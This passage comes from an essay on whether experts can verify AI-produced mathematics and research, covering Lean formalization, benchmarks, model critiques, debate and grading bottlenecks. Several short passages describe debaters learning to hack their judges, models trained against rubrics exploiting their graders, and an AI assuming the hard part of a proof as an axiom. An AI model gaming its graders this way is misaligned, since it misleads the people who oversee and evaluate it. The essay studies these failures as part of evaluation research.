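First Proof's *Third Batch* (2026) describes a change to the grading that scored correctness, exposition and attribution separately. Another change let graders deduct points for wrong answers. *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026) reports that correctness scores ran from −1 to 1, and that a solution counted as correct at 0.5 or above. If a correct proof earns 1 and a wrong one loses 1, submitting an answer raises the expected score only when it is more likely right than wrong. Anthropic's system, Siege, withheld five of its ten answers and got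 three of the other five right. Nobody has to referee a withheld answer, so the rule saves expert time as well as rewarding honesty about what a system can prove.

### Letting Lean check the steps

When a proof is written in the proof checker Lean, no one has to look for skipped steps. In *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, Hales (2026) describes a formal proof as one checked exhaustively, down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. Each step must follow from earlier ones by fixed rules, so a proof can't cover a gap with a phrase like "by standard arguments".

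In *The Referee Was Right, and So Was Lean*, Fukui (2026), a forensic psychiatrist, describes submitting to a journal a long paper arguing that no 3 × 3 magic square consists of nine different square numbers. A reviewer declined to look for an error, saying that such papers almost always contain one, and suggested formalizing the argument in Lean with the help of AI agents.

Fukui, who had never used Lean, spent several months checking the paper's proof in it, and one step failed. The paper had assumed that an expression never takes a square value because it isn't the square of a polynomial. That doesn't follow, since *t*² + 1 isn't the square of a polynomial but equals 1, a square number, when *t* = 0. To get Lean to accept the rest of the proof, Fukui had to state the missing claim as an explicit assumption. A reader can now start with that claim instead of the first of sixty pages.

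Until recently, formalizing a major proof took so long that it couldn't replace refereeing. Fukui's history of proof checking covers the first three cases in this table:

| Theorem | Who formalized it | Time taken |
|---|---|---|
| Kepler conjecture, on packing spheres | Thomas Hales's project | 2003 to 2014 |
| A central theorem of condensed mathematics | The Lean community | December 2020 to July 2022 |
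| Fermat's Last Theorem | Claude, largely by itself | 11 days, announced in September 2026 |
| Classification of finite simple groups | AI agents directed by Axiom Math's staff | 24 days, announced in October 2026 |

The last case is the classification of finite simple groups, which is a complete list of them. These groups are the building blocks of all finite groups, somewhat as primes are of whole numbers. The human proof runs to about 15,000 pages, in hundreds of articles by about a hundred authors. Mathematicians announced it as complete in 1983, but one case of the proof stayed open until 2004 and took more than 1,200 pages to close. Fukui notes that no referee ever read the whole proof.

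Axiom Math's agents processed about 625 pages a day and found mostly minor errors in the published arguments. First Proof's solutions, which could be up to 12 pages long, each took about 12 hours of expert time to referee, or at least an hour per page. At that rate, refereeing 15,000 pages would take one person more than seven years of full-time work.

Ordinary mathematicians can also use the method. *Lean for the working mathematician* (Taylor, 2026) gives instructions that anyone with a subscription to a frontier model can follow to verify their own papers.

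### Correct answers to the wrong question

Experts still have to judge whether the formal statement matches the intended problem and whether anyone has already proved it. A study of problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős shows that this can take a lot of work.

Google DeepMind's researchers gave an AI system 700 problems that a public database listed as open. A model screened the answers, and human experts then judged the ones that looked promising. The experts found 31.5% of the answers they checked to be technically correct, but only 6.5% were correct and also answered the intended question.

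This can happen because mathematicians often leave obvious conditions unstated. Suppose a problem asks whether infinitely many whole numbers satisfy

*a*³ + *b*³ = *c*³ + *d*³

A model could answer yes by setting *c* = *a* and *d* = *b*. This proof is correct but worthless, because the author obviously wanted two different pairs. The example is invented, but a proof checker would accept such an answer if the formal statement didn't require the pairs to be different.

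The experts also had to search the literature. *From Solvers to Research* (2026), a survey, reports that the study classified 13 of the 700 problems as addressed. Five had seemingly new solutions, and the other eight turned out to have solutions in the literature already. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) credits the system with only four autonomous solutions. It also describes Erdős Problem 397, one of several for which OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro wrote a proof that another AI system formalized in Lean. The proof was fine, but the result wasn't new, since the same problem was later found to have appeared in a 2012 test for selecting China's Math Olympiad team.

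### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

The largest test so far of who checks AI mathematics began on October 6, 2026, when OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model. They report solutions or progress on 372 problems, out of about 4,000 that OpenAI had given the model, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026).

OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts the day after releasing them. A sign error invalidated an argument in one, and the other two depended on the same construction (Retraction Watch, *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*, 2026). In *On mass-produced math* (2026), Leech, Fraser and Grietzer count another 14 that had needed repairs by October 10, which they consider normal for research at this level.

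About 45% of the manuscripts came with Lean code. None of the three withdrawn ones did, according to Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a blog post by the mathematician Kevin Buzzard. Somebody has to read the proofs in the almost 400 papers without Lean code. Nobody seems to have organized refereeing for these papers, so how long a full check would take is unknown. At First Proof's 12 hours per solution, it would take about 4,800 expert hours, or ten meetings like the one at Harvard, each with 30 specialists. That is probably too low, since research papers are often much longer than 12 pages. Leech and colleagues estimate, very roughly, that each result cost between $100 and $1,000 in computing. At $100 an hour, 12 hours of refereeing would cost $1,200, so checking a result by hand may well cost more than producing it.

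The papers with Lean code need some expert time too. Buzzard, quoted by the Mastodon user theHigherGeometer (2026), counts 290 theorems with code and finds that in around 38 cases the code doesn't even state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but its code proves only a corollary from the paper. OpenAI never claimed that the code proved more. Still, a reader who saw only that the paper came with Lean code could easily conclude that a computer had checked the main result.

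Comparing a formal statement with a paper takes much less work than refereeing the proof. If an expert needed two hours per theorem, which is only a guess, checking all 290 would take 580 hours, compared with about 3,500 hours to referee the same number of proofs. But someone still has to do it, and on November 12, five weeks after the release, Buzzard wrote that in many cases the necessary tests had not yet been done systematically.

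The problem gets worse when anyone can submit. The website Left to Solve lists 45,232 open problems and invites visitors to point an AI agent at one. Media reports on December 1 put the number solved at 2,616. Number 10's *Left to Solve AI Math Claims Face Verification Concerns* (2026) objects that thousands of machine-accepted submissions still need human judgment, and that reviewers have already classified many as addressing the wrong question. Number 10 is a blog skeptical of the project, but its complaint fits what the experts found with the Erdős problems.

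### A proof certified in a day

Checking can be very fast if people agree on the formal statement beforehand. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic released a proof, found with Claude, of the Riemann hypothesis, then the most famous open problem about prime numbers. He posted a four-page note and 17 million lines of Lean code, but no paper for a referee to read. The organizations behind Lean and its mathematical library, Mathlib, certified the proof the next day.

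Fukui describes how volunteers checked the proof. They rebuilt the code on their own machines. They listed its axioms, because an AI could assume the hard part instead of proving it. They used two independent tools to confirm that the theorem was exactly the Riemann hypothesis as Mathlib states it. Finally, they ran the proof through several independently written checkers, in case Lean's own checker had a bug.

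Experts had done the slow part years earlier, when they wrote and debated Mathlib's version of the Riemann hypothesis, which says that certain zeros of the zeta function all lie on one line. The zeta function has no value at the point 1, but Lean requires every function to have a value everywhere, so the library's definition gave it a value there that nobody had chosen. If that value had been zero, an early version of the formal hypothesis would have been false for a trivial reason. Two mathematicians proved that the value is about −0.98, and the current version excludes the point anyway.

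Fukui concludes that, for problems like this one, the real review now happens in writing the statement. That seems right for famous problems, because many people want them stated correctly. *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) applies the same idea to a benchmark of 68 open problems, whose solutions a model must prove in Lean. When an AI system both states and proves a theorem, there is no prior agreement on the statement, so an expert has to read it with some suspicion.

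A hastily built library could make that reading harder. In *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026) support large-scale formalization but warn that rushing it would probably do lasting damage. One reason to worry is that a formal theorem's meaning depends on every definition it uses, so a poor definition can affect thousands of later results.

### Questions without a fixed answer

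A proof checker couldn't have graded some of First Proof's problems, because they had no single statement to prove. One problem was to find the probabilities for which a certain inequality holds. The mathematicians who set the problem had proved the inequality only for probabilities up to 10⁻⁴⁶, but they suspect it holds up to one third. ProofCouncil missed their main idea but proved the inequality for a different set of values, some of them apparently new. The referees passed its answer with minor revisions. Lean could have confirmed each claim, but someone had to decide whether a partial answer was enough.

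Another problem asked for a combinatorial formula, one that explains certain numbers by counting something. Three systems found correct formulas, all different from each other and from the human one. The referees thought ProofCouncil's was the nicest of the three but more contrived than the human formula. Mathematicians care about this difference because a natural formula is more likely to explain why the numbers are what they are.

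People also have to judge whether a result is important. By July 2026, a counterexample found with Claude Fable had disproved the Jacobian conjecture, a famous claim in algebra, in three or more dimensions. Checking the counterexample is a quick calculation, but experts mostly care about the two-dimensional case, which remains open. Most of the 372 problems in OpenAI's release are much less famous than the Riemann hypothesis, so it takes a referee to judge how much they matter.

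Understanding a proof can also take much longer than certifying it. Alpöge said he had not yet mastered the mathematics surrounding his own proof. Within five days of its release, a rewrite had reduced the 17 million lines to about 113,000, which is still far too long to read like a paper. Three mathematicians have proposed a public collaboration to produce a version that people can follow. Fukui argues that this is now the central scholarly task, because mathematicians can't apply the method to other problems until somebody understands why it works.

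## Can anyone grade a model that is better than the graders?

If a model writes a proof in Lean, a program can check every step, so nobody has to be a better mathematician than the model. Most expert work can't be checked that way, so evaluators measure how often a model, or a model grader, agrees with experts. That measure becomes misleading once the model is right more often than the experts.

### Agreement when the experts are wrong

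Suppose experts answer yes-or-no questions correctly 80% of the time, a model is right 95% of the time, and their mistakes are independent. They give the same answer when both are right or both are wrong:

0.80 × 0.95 + 0.20 × 0.05 = 0.77

The table compares this model with some others.

| Model | Correct answers | Agreement with the experts |
|---|---|---|
| As accurate as the experts, with independent mistakes | 80% | 68% |
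| Better than the experts | 95% | 77% |
| Perfect | 100% | 80% |
| Copies the experts, including their mistakes | 80% | 100% |

The better model disagrees with the experts on 23% of questions and is right in about five out of six of those cases. An evaluator who uses the experts' answers as the answer key counts every disagreement as the model's mistake. This still ranks models correctly as long as their mistakes are independent of the experts', because better models then agree with the experts more often. But a model that has learned to predict what experts will say scores higher than all of them, and training on expert verdicts encourages models to do this.

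A panel of experts helps if its members make different mistakes. If five experts are each right 80% of the time and their errors are independent, the majority will be right 94% of the time. A panel doesn't help if the experts share a misconception.

TASTE, a benchmark that Anthropic describes on its Alignment Science blog, shows how hard it is to grade a model that may be better than its graders. It has 92 pairs of proposals for AI safety research and measures how often a model prefers the same proposal as experienced researchers. Human researchers agree with the benchmark's labels an estimated 77% of the time, even though Anthropic looked for cases where people agree. A model that scores 85% may have better judgment than a typical researcher, or it may just be better at predicting which proposal most researchers prefer. A model with much better judgment than the researchers could score below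 77%.

High agreement isn't safe for comparing models even when the experts are always right. Dorner and colleagues worked out the worst case. If a model grader agrees with the correct verdicts on a share *r* of answers, its average score for a model can be off by 1 − *r* in either direction, so only gaps larger than

2 × (1 − *r*)

are certain to be real. At 85% agreement, that is 30 points. To be sure of ranking models that are two points apart, the grader would need 99% agreement on each of them. Real graders are rarely this unlucky, but it does happen to some extent. When Llama 3 70B, which is 79% accurate on the exam questions in MMLU, supplied the answer key for ten leading models, it badly scrambled their ranking.

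### When checking is easier than producing

Experts may still be able to grade a model that is better than they are, because it is often much easier to recognize a good answer than to find one. This is clearly true for some mathematics. A Hadamard matrix is a square grid of 1s and −1s in which any two rows match in exactly half of their positions. Nobody knew of one with 668 rows until August 2026, when an Anthropic researcher reported a solution and credited three people and Claude. Epoch AI provisionally counts the problem as solved by AI. A computer can check such a grid in seconds by comparing about 223,000 pairs of rows. A counterexample to a conjecture is usually just as easy to check.

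Someone who could never have written a program can still run it and see whether it works, but this is a slightly weaker check because it covers only the inputs they try. In METR's study, maintainers would have rejected about half of the patches that had passed the tests.

Checking a research strategy may be no easier than choosing one. To judge whether a laboratory should spend next year on one approach, a grader has to estimate what the other approaches would have produced, which is most of the work of choosing a strategy. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) call this a hard-to-supervise fuzzy task, meaning that it has no clear criteria and that human judgment of it is systematically flawed. Their historical example is the aether, a medium that 19th-century physicists widely believed carried light waves. Asking more physicists wouldn't have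 corrected the mistake, which persisted until later experiments and Einstein's special relativity.

Bowkis and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute expect mistakes in research done by AI to be harder to catch than mistakes in research done by humans. If training rewards work that reviewers approve of, the remaining mistakes will tend to be ones that reviewers miss. Some will also be mistakes that no person would make. For instance, an agent might write a test for scheming (secretly pursuing its own goals) and name the file `scheming_test.py`, which would reveal the test to the model being tested. Their argument is not based on an experiment, but the point about training fits what happened when models trained against rubrics learned to exploit their graders.

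A long report with one hidden flaw is difficult for a different reason. Each claim in it may be easy to check, but there are too many of them. Bańka and Chudziak (2026), in *More Claims, Less Evidence*, calculate how much a successful spot check is worth. If a report has *n* claims, *f* of them false, and a reviewer checks *b* at random, the chance that the reviewer misses every false one is

*q* = (ways to choose *b* of the *n* − *f* true claims) ÷ (ways to choose *b* of all *n* claims)

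A flawless report always passes. If half of all reports are flawless, the share of passing reports that are flawless is 1 ÷ (1 + *q*). The table applies this formula to reports with two false claims when the reviewer checks five claims.

| Claims in the report | Chance of missing both false claims | Chance that a passing report is flawless | Checks needed to raise that chance to 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
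| 10 | 22% | 82% | 5 |
| 20 | 55% | 64% | 10 |
| 40 | 76% | 57% | 20 |
| 80 | 88% | 53% | 40 |

For the longest report, the reviewer learns almost nothing from five successful checks, since the chance was 50% before any checking. The work needed grows in proportion to the report's length, and a model can make a report longer very easily. An expert who knows where mistakes are likely can do better than a random sample, as First Proof's referees did. But the calculation assumes that the reviewer never misjudges a claim.

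### Critiques written by a model

An expert who would never have found a flaw in an 80-claim report may recognize it once somebody points it out. Model-written critiques rely on this. A model lists what it thinks is wrong with the work, and the expert checks each point before giving a verdict. By 2024, Saunders and others had shown that such critiques help people find flaws in summaries, and McAleese and others had shown the same for code. Both groups found that the models sometimes invented problems.

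Current models can find many of the errors in a research paper. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and gave the papers to several frontier models and two commercial review tools. The best system caught 71 errors and the worst caught 30. Together they caught 93, so running several critics is worthwhile. The seven that every system missed were all omissions, where Litvak had deleted information instead of inserting a mistake. This makes sense, because a critic can check every line of a paper without noticing that something is missing. Litvak didn't count false alarms, though, and an expert has to spend time dismissing each one.

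*Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind study, compared how well people and an AI fact-checker could judge whether 1,918 sentences from Gemini's answers were accurate. The AI, which had a search engine, was right 87.7% of the time. People recruited online were right 75.1% of the time, or 80.6% when several of them voted. But on the 280 sentences the AI was unsure about, it was right only 60.5% of the time, compared with 71.3% for the human votes. Using the human votes for these sentences and the AI's verdicts for the rest raised overall accuracy to 89.3%.

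Jain and colleagues then gave people different parts of the AI's work on the hard sentences. The most useful version showed only the AI's search results and the quotes it had selected, and overall accuracy with it reached 91.3%. When people also saw the AI's reasoning and verdict, they did much better on sentences it had judged correctly but worse on those it had got wrong. *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026) similarly reports that when people checked answers against a source document, a model's explanations made them faster but also more likely to accept wrong answers.

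The benefit didn't last. As the fact-checkers gained practice, their accuracy without help rose from 75.1% to 82.7%. The quotes then made no clear difference, and seeing the AI's reasoning, verdict and confidence lowered their accuracy. The method also depends on finding cases where people are still better than the AI. If there are none, handing any of the work to people lowers accuracy.

Specialists have trouble, as these non-specialists did. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts rated teaching videos with help from an AI judge whose output contained some planted errors. The experts caught 44% of the errors and wrongly objected to 10% of the correct output. They also rarely revised their own ratings. They did so in 21% of cases where the AI was wrong and 17% of cases where it was right, so whether the AI was correct made little difference to how often they revised.

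### Debate between models

In a debate, two copies of a strong model defend opposite answers to the same question. A weaker judge, a person or a model, reads the arguments and picks a side. Geoffrey Irving and others proposed this method in 2018, hoping that lying convincingly is harder than exposing a lie. Researchers usually compare it with consultancy, where a single model argues for one answer, whether or not it is correct.

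In early studies from 2023 and 2024, debate helped judges answer questions about a text that only the debaters could see, because the debaters quoted from it. When judges could see everything the debaters could, it helped little or not at all.

The best recent evidence on human judges is *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, by Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026). They recruited 507 people online and asked them to choose between two statements about little-known developments in science and technology. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 then debated the statements in three turns of at most 100 words each, and the participants chose again. About half of the participants began with a false belief about the topic, so their accuracy started near or below 50%.

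| What people saw and how they decided | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| Consultancy, one person | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| Debate, one person | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Debate, group vote | 43.1% | 62.5% |
| Debate, group vote weighted by confidence | 45.8% | 65.3% |

The three gains from debate are statistically significant. Debate evidently corrects some false beliefs, and voting afterward helps a little more. But these judges were still wrong at least a third of the time, far too often for grading a frontier model. Experts would start from a better position, but the experiment doesn't show how much debate would help them.

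Debate was less reliable for model judges. GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, a drop that could be due to chance.

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) offers an explanation for such mixed results. In its version of debate, one model solves a programming problem or a logic puzzle, a critic says whether it agrees with the solution, and a weaker judge decides whether the solution is correct. Compared with consultancy, this helped in three of five pairings of models. For example, Gemini 3 Flash solved only 12.5% of the puzzles itself, but with a critic it judged Gemini 3.1 Pro's solutions more accurately, gaining 14 points in macro F1.

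In the two pairings where debate didn't help, the critic was no better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones. The judge also checked the solutions less often when there was a critic. Five pairings are too few to establish that debate helps only when the critic is better than the judge at this task, but the condition is sensible and easy to test before relying on a critic.

Elasky and colleagues also removed the rebuttals, so that the judge saw only the solution and the critic's first statement. This made no measurable difference. A debate may therefore be no more useful for grading than a single good critique, which is cheaper.

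The best-known failure of debate is judge hacking, in which debaters learn to win by exploiting the judge's biases rather than by being right. Carro and colleagues cite 2026 work by Wells and others in which training debaters against a weaker model judge made them more accurate at mathematics but also taught them to hack the judge. Debate can also fail if an argument is so long and tangled that the honest side can't show the judge where the argument goes wrong.

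### Splitting a task into parts

A grader who can't judge a whole piece of work may be able to judge its parts. Someone divides the requirements into smaller ones, as in PaperBench's rubrics, the grader checks each one separately, and a formula combines the verdicts.

*Sharding Prevents LLM Oversight Failures and Adversarial Exploitation* (Akinwande, Kolter and Nayebi, 2026) measured how much it helps a model grader to mark criteria in small groups. The test used a PaperBench replication for which experts had marked 116 criteria. When Claude Opus 4.8 marked all 116 in a single request, its agreement with the experts (kappa) was 0.60, and allowing it far more computation in that request didn't help. When it marked small groups of criteria in separate requests, kappa rose to 0.79. With the criteria split up, Claude Sonnet 4.6, a weaker model, reached 0.75, compared with 0.68 for Claude Opus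 4.6 when it marked them all at once.

The benefit of splitting up the criteria depends on how much the grader has to do. On legal documents, splitting up the full set raised Opus 4.8's kappa only from 0.61 to 0.66. On clinical trials with 22 questions, it helped the weakest model and made no clear difference to the stronger ones. Splitting too far can also hurt. In one test, grading 32 criteria at a time gave a kappa of 0.86, compared with 0.73 for one at a time, and used about a twenty-third as much input. RAND found that splitting often made grading worse, but a model had written the smaller criteria in that study, while experts wrote the ones used here.

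All these figures measure agreement with experts, so they show that splitting makes a model a better substitute for an expert. They can't show whether splitting would help anyone grade work that the experts misjudge.

Splitting fails when the parts are as hard to judge as the whole, or when they are hard to put together. Bowkis and colleagues are most worried about combining evidence. Suppose three safety tests each have a 10% chance of missing a dangerous flaw. If the tests are independent, the chance that all three miss it is 0.1%. If they share the same blind spot, it is 10%. A grader could check each test carefully, find no fault, and still underestimate the risk by a factor of a hundred by assuming they are independent. To catch the shared blind spot, someone has to examine how the tests relate to each other. Bowkis and colleagues, who include Irving, argue that debate doesn't yet have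 a good solution to this problem either.

### Open problems that a program can check

Critiques, debate and splitting all end in somebody's opinion. Some graders now gather evidence first, for instance by running the code or looking up the sources. *A Survey on Agent-as-a-Judge* (You, Cai and colleagues, 2026) reports uneven gains in a comparison of five such graders on three benchmarks. The alternative is to grade by outcome, so that it doesn't matter whether any expert could have predicted the result.

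By the end of July 2026, FrontierMath: Open Problems had 50 unsolved mathematics problems, each with its own program for checking solutions. According to Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath*, most of the problems ask for a specific object that is hard to find but easy to check, such as whole numbers that solve an equation. Each frontier model gets four attempts at every problem, and a mathematician confirms any solution that the program accepts. Epoch AI then retires the problem, so models don't get a percentage score. Epoch AI notes that a fixed list also shows how many problems AI can't solve, which is hard to tell from announcements of its successes.

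Checking solutions by program takes expert time too, but mostly before any model is tested. Mathematicians propose the problems, and an editorial board decides whether they are interesting enough. Writing the checking programs also takes a lot of labor, and paying mathematicians is the project's main cost. Once testing starts, experts are needed only when a program accepts a solution.

The early decisions can be wrong, and some came to light only later:

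- Epoch AI removed two problems in July because their programs couldn't recognize correct solutions reliably enough.
- The first problem that AI solved was a conjecture that Epoch AI's *First AI solution on FrontierMath* described as publishable in a specialist journal. Epoch AI later removed it as not notable enough.
- The programs can't tell who had the ideas. After people and AI had solved several problems together, Epoch AI introduced a "human + AI" label in September.

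The method also covers only part of mathematics. A program can confirm that an object has the required properties, but not that no such object exists, and most important theorems aren't about finding an object. Epoch AI guesses that 10% to 40% of its problems have no solution that its programs could accept, so a model may fail on a problem because no acceptable solution exists.

Open problems can also run out. FrontierMath Erdős, the related set that requires solutions in Lean, gives each model one attempt per problem, with a $300 budget and a 72-hour limit. The more than 700 manuscripts that OpenAI released in October solved many of its problems, according to Epoch AI, and later models may see those solutions in training. Optimization problems stay useful for longer. Epoch AI points to tests such as AlgoTune, which measures how much a model can speed up numerical programs. A score above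 the human baseline is as meaningful as one below it, because it still measures how much faster the program runs.

### Comparing researchers by their results

Experiments can also show who was right. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) compares models with human experts by how efficiently they choose experiments. It has eight open-ended AI research tasks, such as selecting training data for a language model. The model or person being tested proposes an experiment in words, and a separate agent, always Claude Opus 4.8, writes the code and reports the results. The model or person then interprets the results and proposes the next experiment. A run ends after 40 hours of use on one H100, a powerful AI chip, or 120 hours of elapsed time.

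A program scores the final result on data that the researcher never saw. The main measure is

compute multiplier = chip hours the expert needs to reach a score ÷ chip hours the model needs to reach it

If the expert needs 40 hours and the model needs 20, the multiplier is 2. Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts, at least two for each task, and used the best human attempt as the standard. The experts had recently worked at places such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Oxford, and they weren't allowed to use AI to design experiments or interpret results.

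Claude Opus 5.5 had a multiplier of 2.3, so on average it reached the same scores with less than half the computing time. The margin of error is wide, from 1.15 to 4.37, but all of it is above 1. A run with Opus cost an average of $282, compared with $9,123 for a human expert. Most of the expert's cost was salary, at $119 an hour for about 70 hours of work per attempt. Evaluators don't have to repeat the human attempts when a new model comes out.

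Efficiency has doubled about every three months since December 2025. The quality of the final results, regardless of computing time, has doubled only about every 15 months, with no sign of speeding up. The efficiency trend is therefore a poor guide to how quickly results are improving.

TasteVal avoids TASTE's problem because a model with better judgment than every expert would get a higher score. This works only because its tasks have quick, clear outcomes. Scoring typically takes under ten minutes, and someone else has already chosen the research problem. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four tasks, so that models had to work out what progress would look like, Claude Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54. With so few tasks, the drop could be chance, and the model was compared with experts who had seen the scoring method.

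The transcripts also revealed differences that the scores didn't show. The best human researchers first measured how much their results varied by luck, then ignored any improvement smaller than that. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check whether a result was luck. A model grader also looked for original ideas in 540 of the models' submissions and found none that introduced a component not already in the literature. The same was true of the experts' submissions.

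### Forecasts and slow outcomes

Experts also don't have to grade forecasts, because evaluators can compare them with what happens. Jaffe and Sherburn gave models descriptions of 1,173 experiments from TasteVal, along with earlier results from the same runs, and asked them to predict each score. Guessing that the last score will repeat gives an error of 0.61. Even a perfect forecaster would have an error of at least 0.21, because repeating the same experiment gives slightly different results. The best models have closed about half of the gap between these two errors. If the trend continues, models will close 90% of it around October 2030.

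This test was quick because the experiments had already been run. When they haven't, experts can usually give an opinion much sooner than the outcome is known. But their opinions can be poor predictions, as Si and colleagues found when researchers spent up to three months carrying out ideas that others had reviewed. For a new drug or a research program, the results can take years, and developers will have replaced the model long before then.

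Sometimes waiting for the outcome is too dangerous. Bowkis and colleagues point out that developers can't learn whether a powerful model is safe by releasing it and seeing whether it causes a catastrophe. Developers have to decide before release, using indirect evidence such as tests on weaker models, and someone has to judge how far to trust that evidence.

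## Does expert grading limit how fast AI research can go?

A week of expert grading adds little time to a six-month research project. If AI did the same research in a day, grading would take up most of the total time. How much this matters for AI research depends on what share of the work is grading and whether other work can continue while the grading is done.

### Amdahl's law

A rule from computing gives the upper limit. In 1967 the computer designer Gene Amdahl argued that extra processors speed up only the part of a program that they can share. If a share *s* of the original time stays fixed and everything else becomes *k* times as fast, then

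total speed-up = 1 ÷ (*s* + (1 − *s*) ÷ *k*)

For example, a project might take 100 days, including 10 days of expert grading. If the other 90 days of work are done ten times as fast, the project takes 19 days, a speed-up of 5.3. If they are done a hundred times as fast, it takes 10.9 days, a speed-up of 9.2. Even if the other work takes no time, the 10 days of grading remain, so the total speed-up never exceeds 1 ÷ *s*, which here is ten.

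### GPT-5's speed with and without review

Patwardhan and colleagues provide real figures for this kind of calculation. On GDPval's 220 published tasks, experts took an average of 404 minutes to do a task and 109 minutes to review a model's attempt. GPT-5 was 90 times as fast as the experts, taking about 4.5 minutes per task. Its win rate against the experts' work was 39%, and every loss is counted as a failure in the calculation.

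Suppose an expert lets GPT-5 try a task once, reviews the result, and does the whole task by hand if GPT-5 failed. The average time is

4.5 + 109 + 0.61 × 404 ≈ 360 minutes

Since 404 ÷ 360 is 1.12, the expert works only 1.12 times as fast as without GPT-5.

The expert could instead keep asking GPT-5 until it succeeds. Each try takes 113.5 minutes, including the review. With a 39% chance of success each time, it takes an average of 1 ÷ 0.39, or about 2.6 tries:

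(4.5 + 109) ÷ 0.39 ≈ 291 minutes

This gives a speed-up of 404 ÷ 291, or 1.39. The same calculations for the older OpenAI models give these results:

| Model | Win rate | Speed-up without review | Speed-up with one try | Speed-up with repeated tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12.5% | 327 | 0.87 | 0.46 |
| o4-mini | 29.1% | 186 | 1.02 | 1.06 |
| o3 | 35.2% | 161 | 1.08 | 1.28 |
| GPT-5 | 39.0% | 90 | 1.12 | 1.39 |

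GPT-4o was the fastest model, but using it made experts slower than working alone. With either method, a model as fast as GPT-5 saves time only if it succeeds more than 28% of the time (113.5 ÷ 404). Extra speed hardly matters, since an instant GPT-5 would have raised the speed-up with one try only from 1.12 to 1.14.

These figures probably overstate how much work experts would have to redo. Patwardhan and colleagues point out that an expert would improve the request after each failure and get quicker at reviewing. Many of the losses were also usable. When other experts rated a sample of them, only about 29% of the ratings were "bad" or "catastrophic". If experts redid only that share of the losses, the average time with one try would fall to about 185 minutes, a speed-up of 2.2. But the calculation leaves out the harm from catastrophic mistakes, which accounted for about 3% of the ratings.

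A better model reduces the redoing but not the reviewing. If a model were instant and never failed, but an expert still reviewed everything it produced, the speed-up would be

404 ÷ 109 ≈ 3.7

If the expert reviewed one output in ten, the average review time per task would fall to 10.9 minutes and the limit on the speed-up would rise to about 37 times. The model's own speed would then matter again. With the model taking 4.5 minutes per task, the speed-up would be about 26 times. But nobody would check the other nine-tenths of the work, which makes sense only if mistakes are rare or easy to fix.

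The limit of 3.7 is also a little unfair to AI, because people's work often gets reviewed too. If reviewing an expert's work also took 109 minutes, the original process would take 513 minutes and the limit would be 4.7.

Research projects can speed up much more before expert grading limits them. In Si, Hashimoto and Yang's study, researchers spent about 4,400 hours carrying out 43 ideas, and reviewing the results took about 160 hours. If the research became instant and the review time stayed the same, the total time would fall by a factor of about 28. But those reviews were quick compared with PaperBench, where grading one project by hand took tens of hours.

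### When research has to wait for a grade

The GDPval calculation assumes that nobody can use a piece of work until an expert has approved it. In AI research, the need to wait for a grade depends on whether it is used to train a model, steer research, or decide on a release and inform others about it.

In reinforcement learning, a model can't learn from an answer until a person or a program has scored it, so training has to wait for grading. A training run might have 500 steps, with 512 answers at each step. If experts graded them at EuroExec's pace of 50 minutes per answer, the run would take over 213,000 expert hours. Even if 512 experts were always available, training would wait 50 minutes at each step, for a total of about 417 hours, or more than ten working weeks.

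Developers therefore use automatic verifiers or model graders for most of this work, so slow expert grading has less effect on how long a training run takes than on which abilities improve. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarizes an article in MIT Technology Review, says that reinforcement learning has driven gains in coding and mathematics. It is harder to use when success is vague or slow to establish, such as when a model has to pick a new research direction.

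Researchers deciding which approach to pursue next have to wait for a grade only if the next experiment depends on it and nothing else is worth running in the meantime. Developers compare approaches very often. Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026) gives the example of Pythia, a set of 16 research models with 154 saved versions each, or 2,464 in total. Grading every version once on GDPval's 220 tasks would take experts almost a million hours.

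A proxy that takes less work is often enough to tell which version is better. Hugging Face describes work by Perlitz and others on HELM, a broad collection of language tests, that used 100 to 200 times less computing and still produced nearly the same ranking of models. Their method runs quick tests on every model and thorough tests on only the best ones. Something similar could work for expert grading. If a model grader picked the best three of 20 versions, experts could grade those three in about 1,200 hours, instead of spending 8,000 hours on all 20.

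The savings in computing don't prove that this would work with experts, because a model grader might wrongly discard the best version. The savings are also smaller for harder tests. On tests of agents, the methods that Hugging Face reviews can reduce computing by a factor of only 2 to 3.5 while keeping the ranking reliable.

Expert grading delays a model's release if the developer waits for the results, but research on the next model can continue either way. Outside experts sometimes give their verdict long after the model is in use. In a May review of Anthropic's February risk report, METR (2026) agreed that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. But it found Anthropic's evidence inadequate, partly because of problems with a staff survey, and its own conclusion relied partly on evidence that emerged after the model's release.

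The same thing happened with a later report. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) was published on November 5 and considers the models that Anthropic had on July 15, almost four months earlier. METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. These reviews judged arguments about risk rather than answers to tasks, but they depended on expert judgment in the same way.

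### The case that expert judgment holds research back

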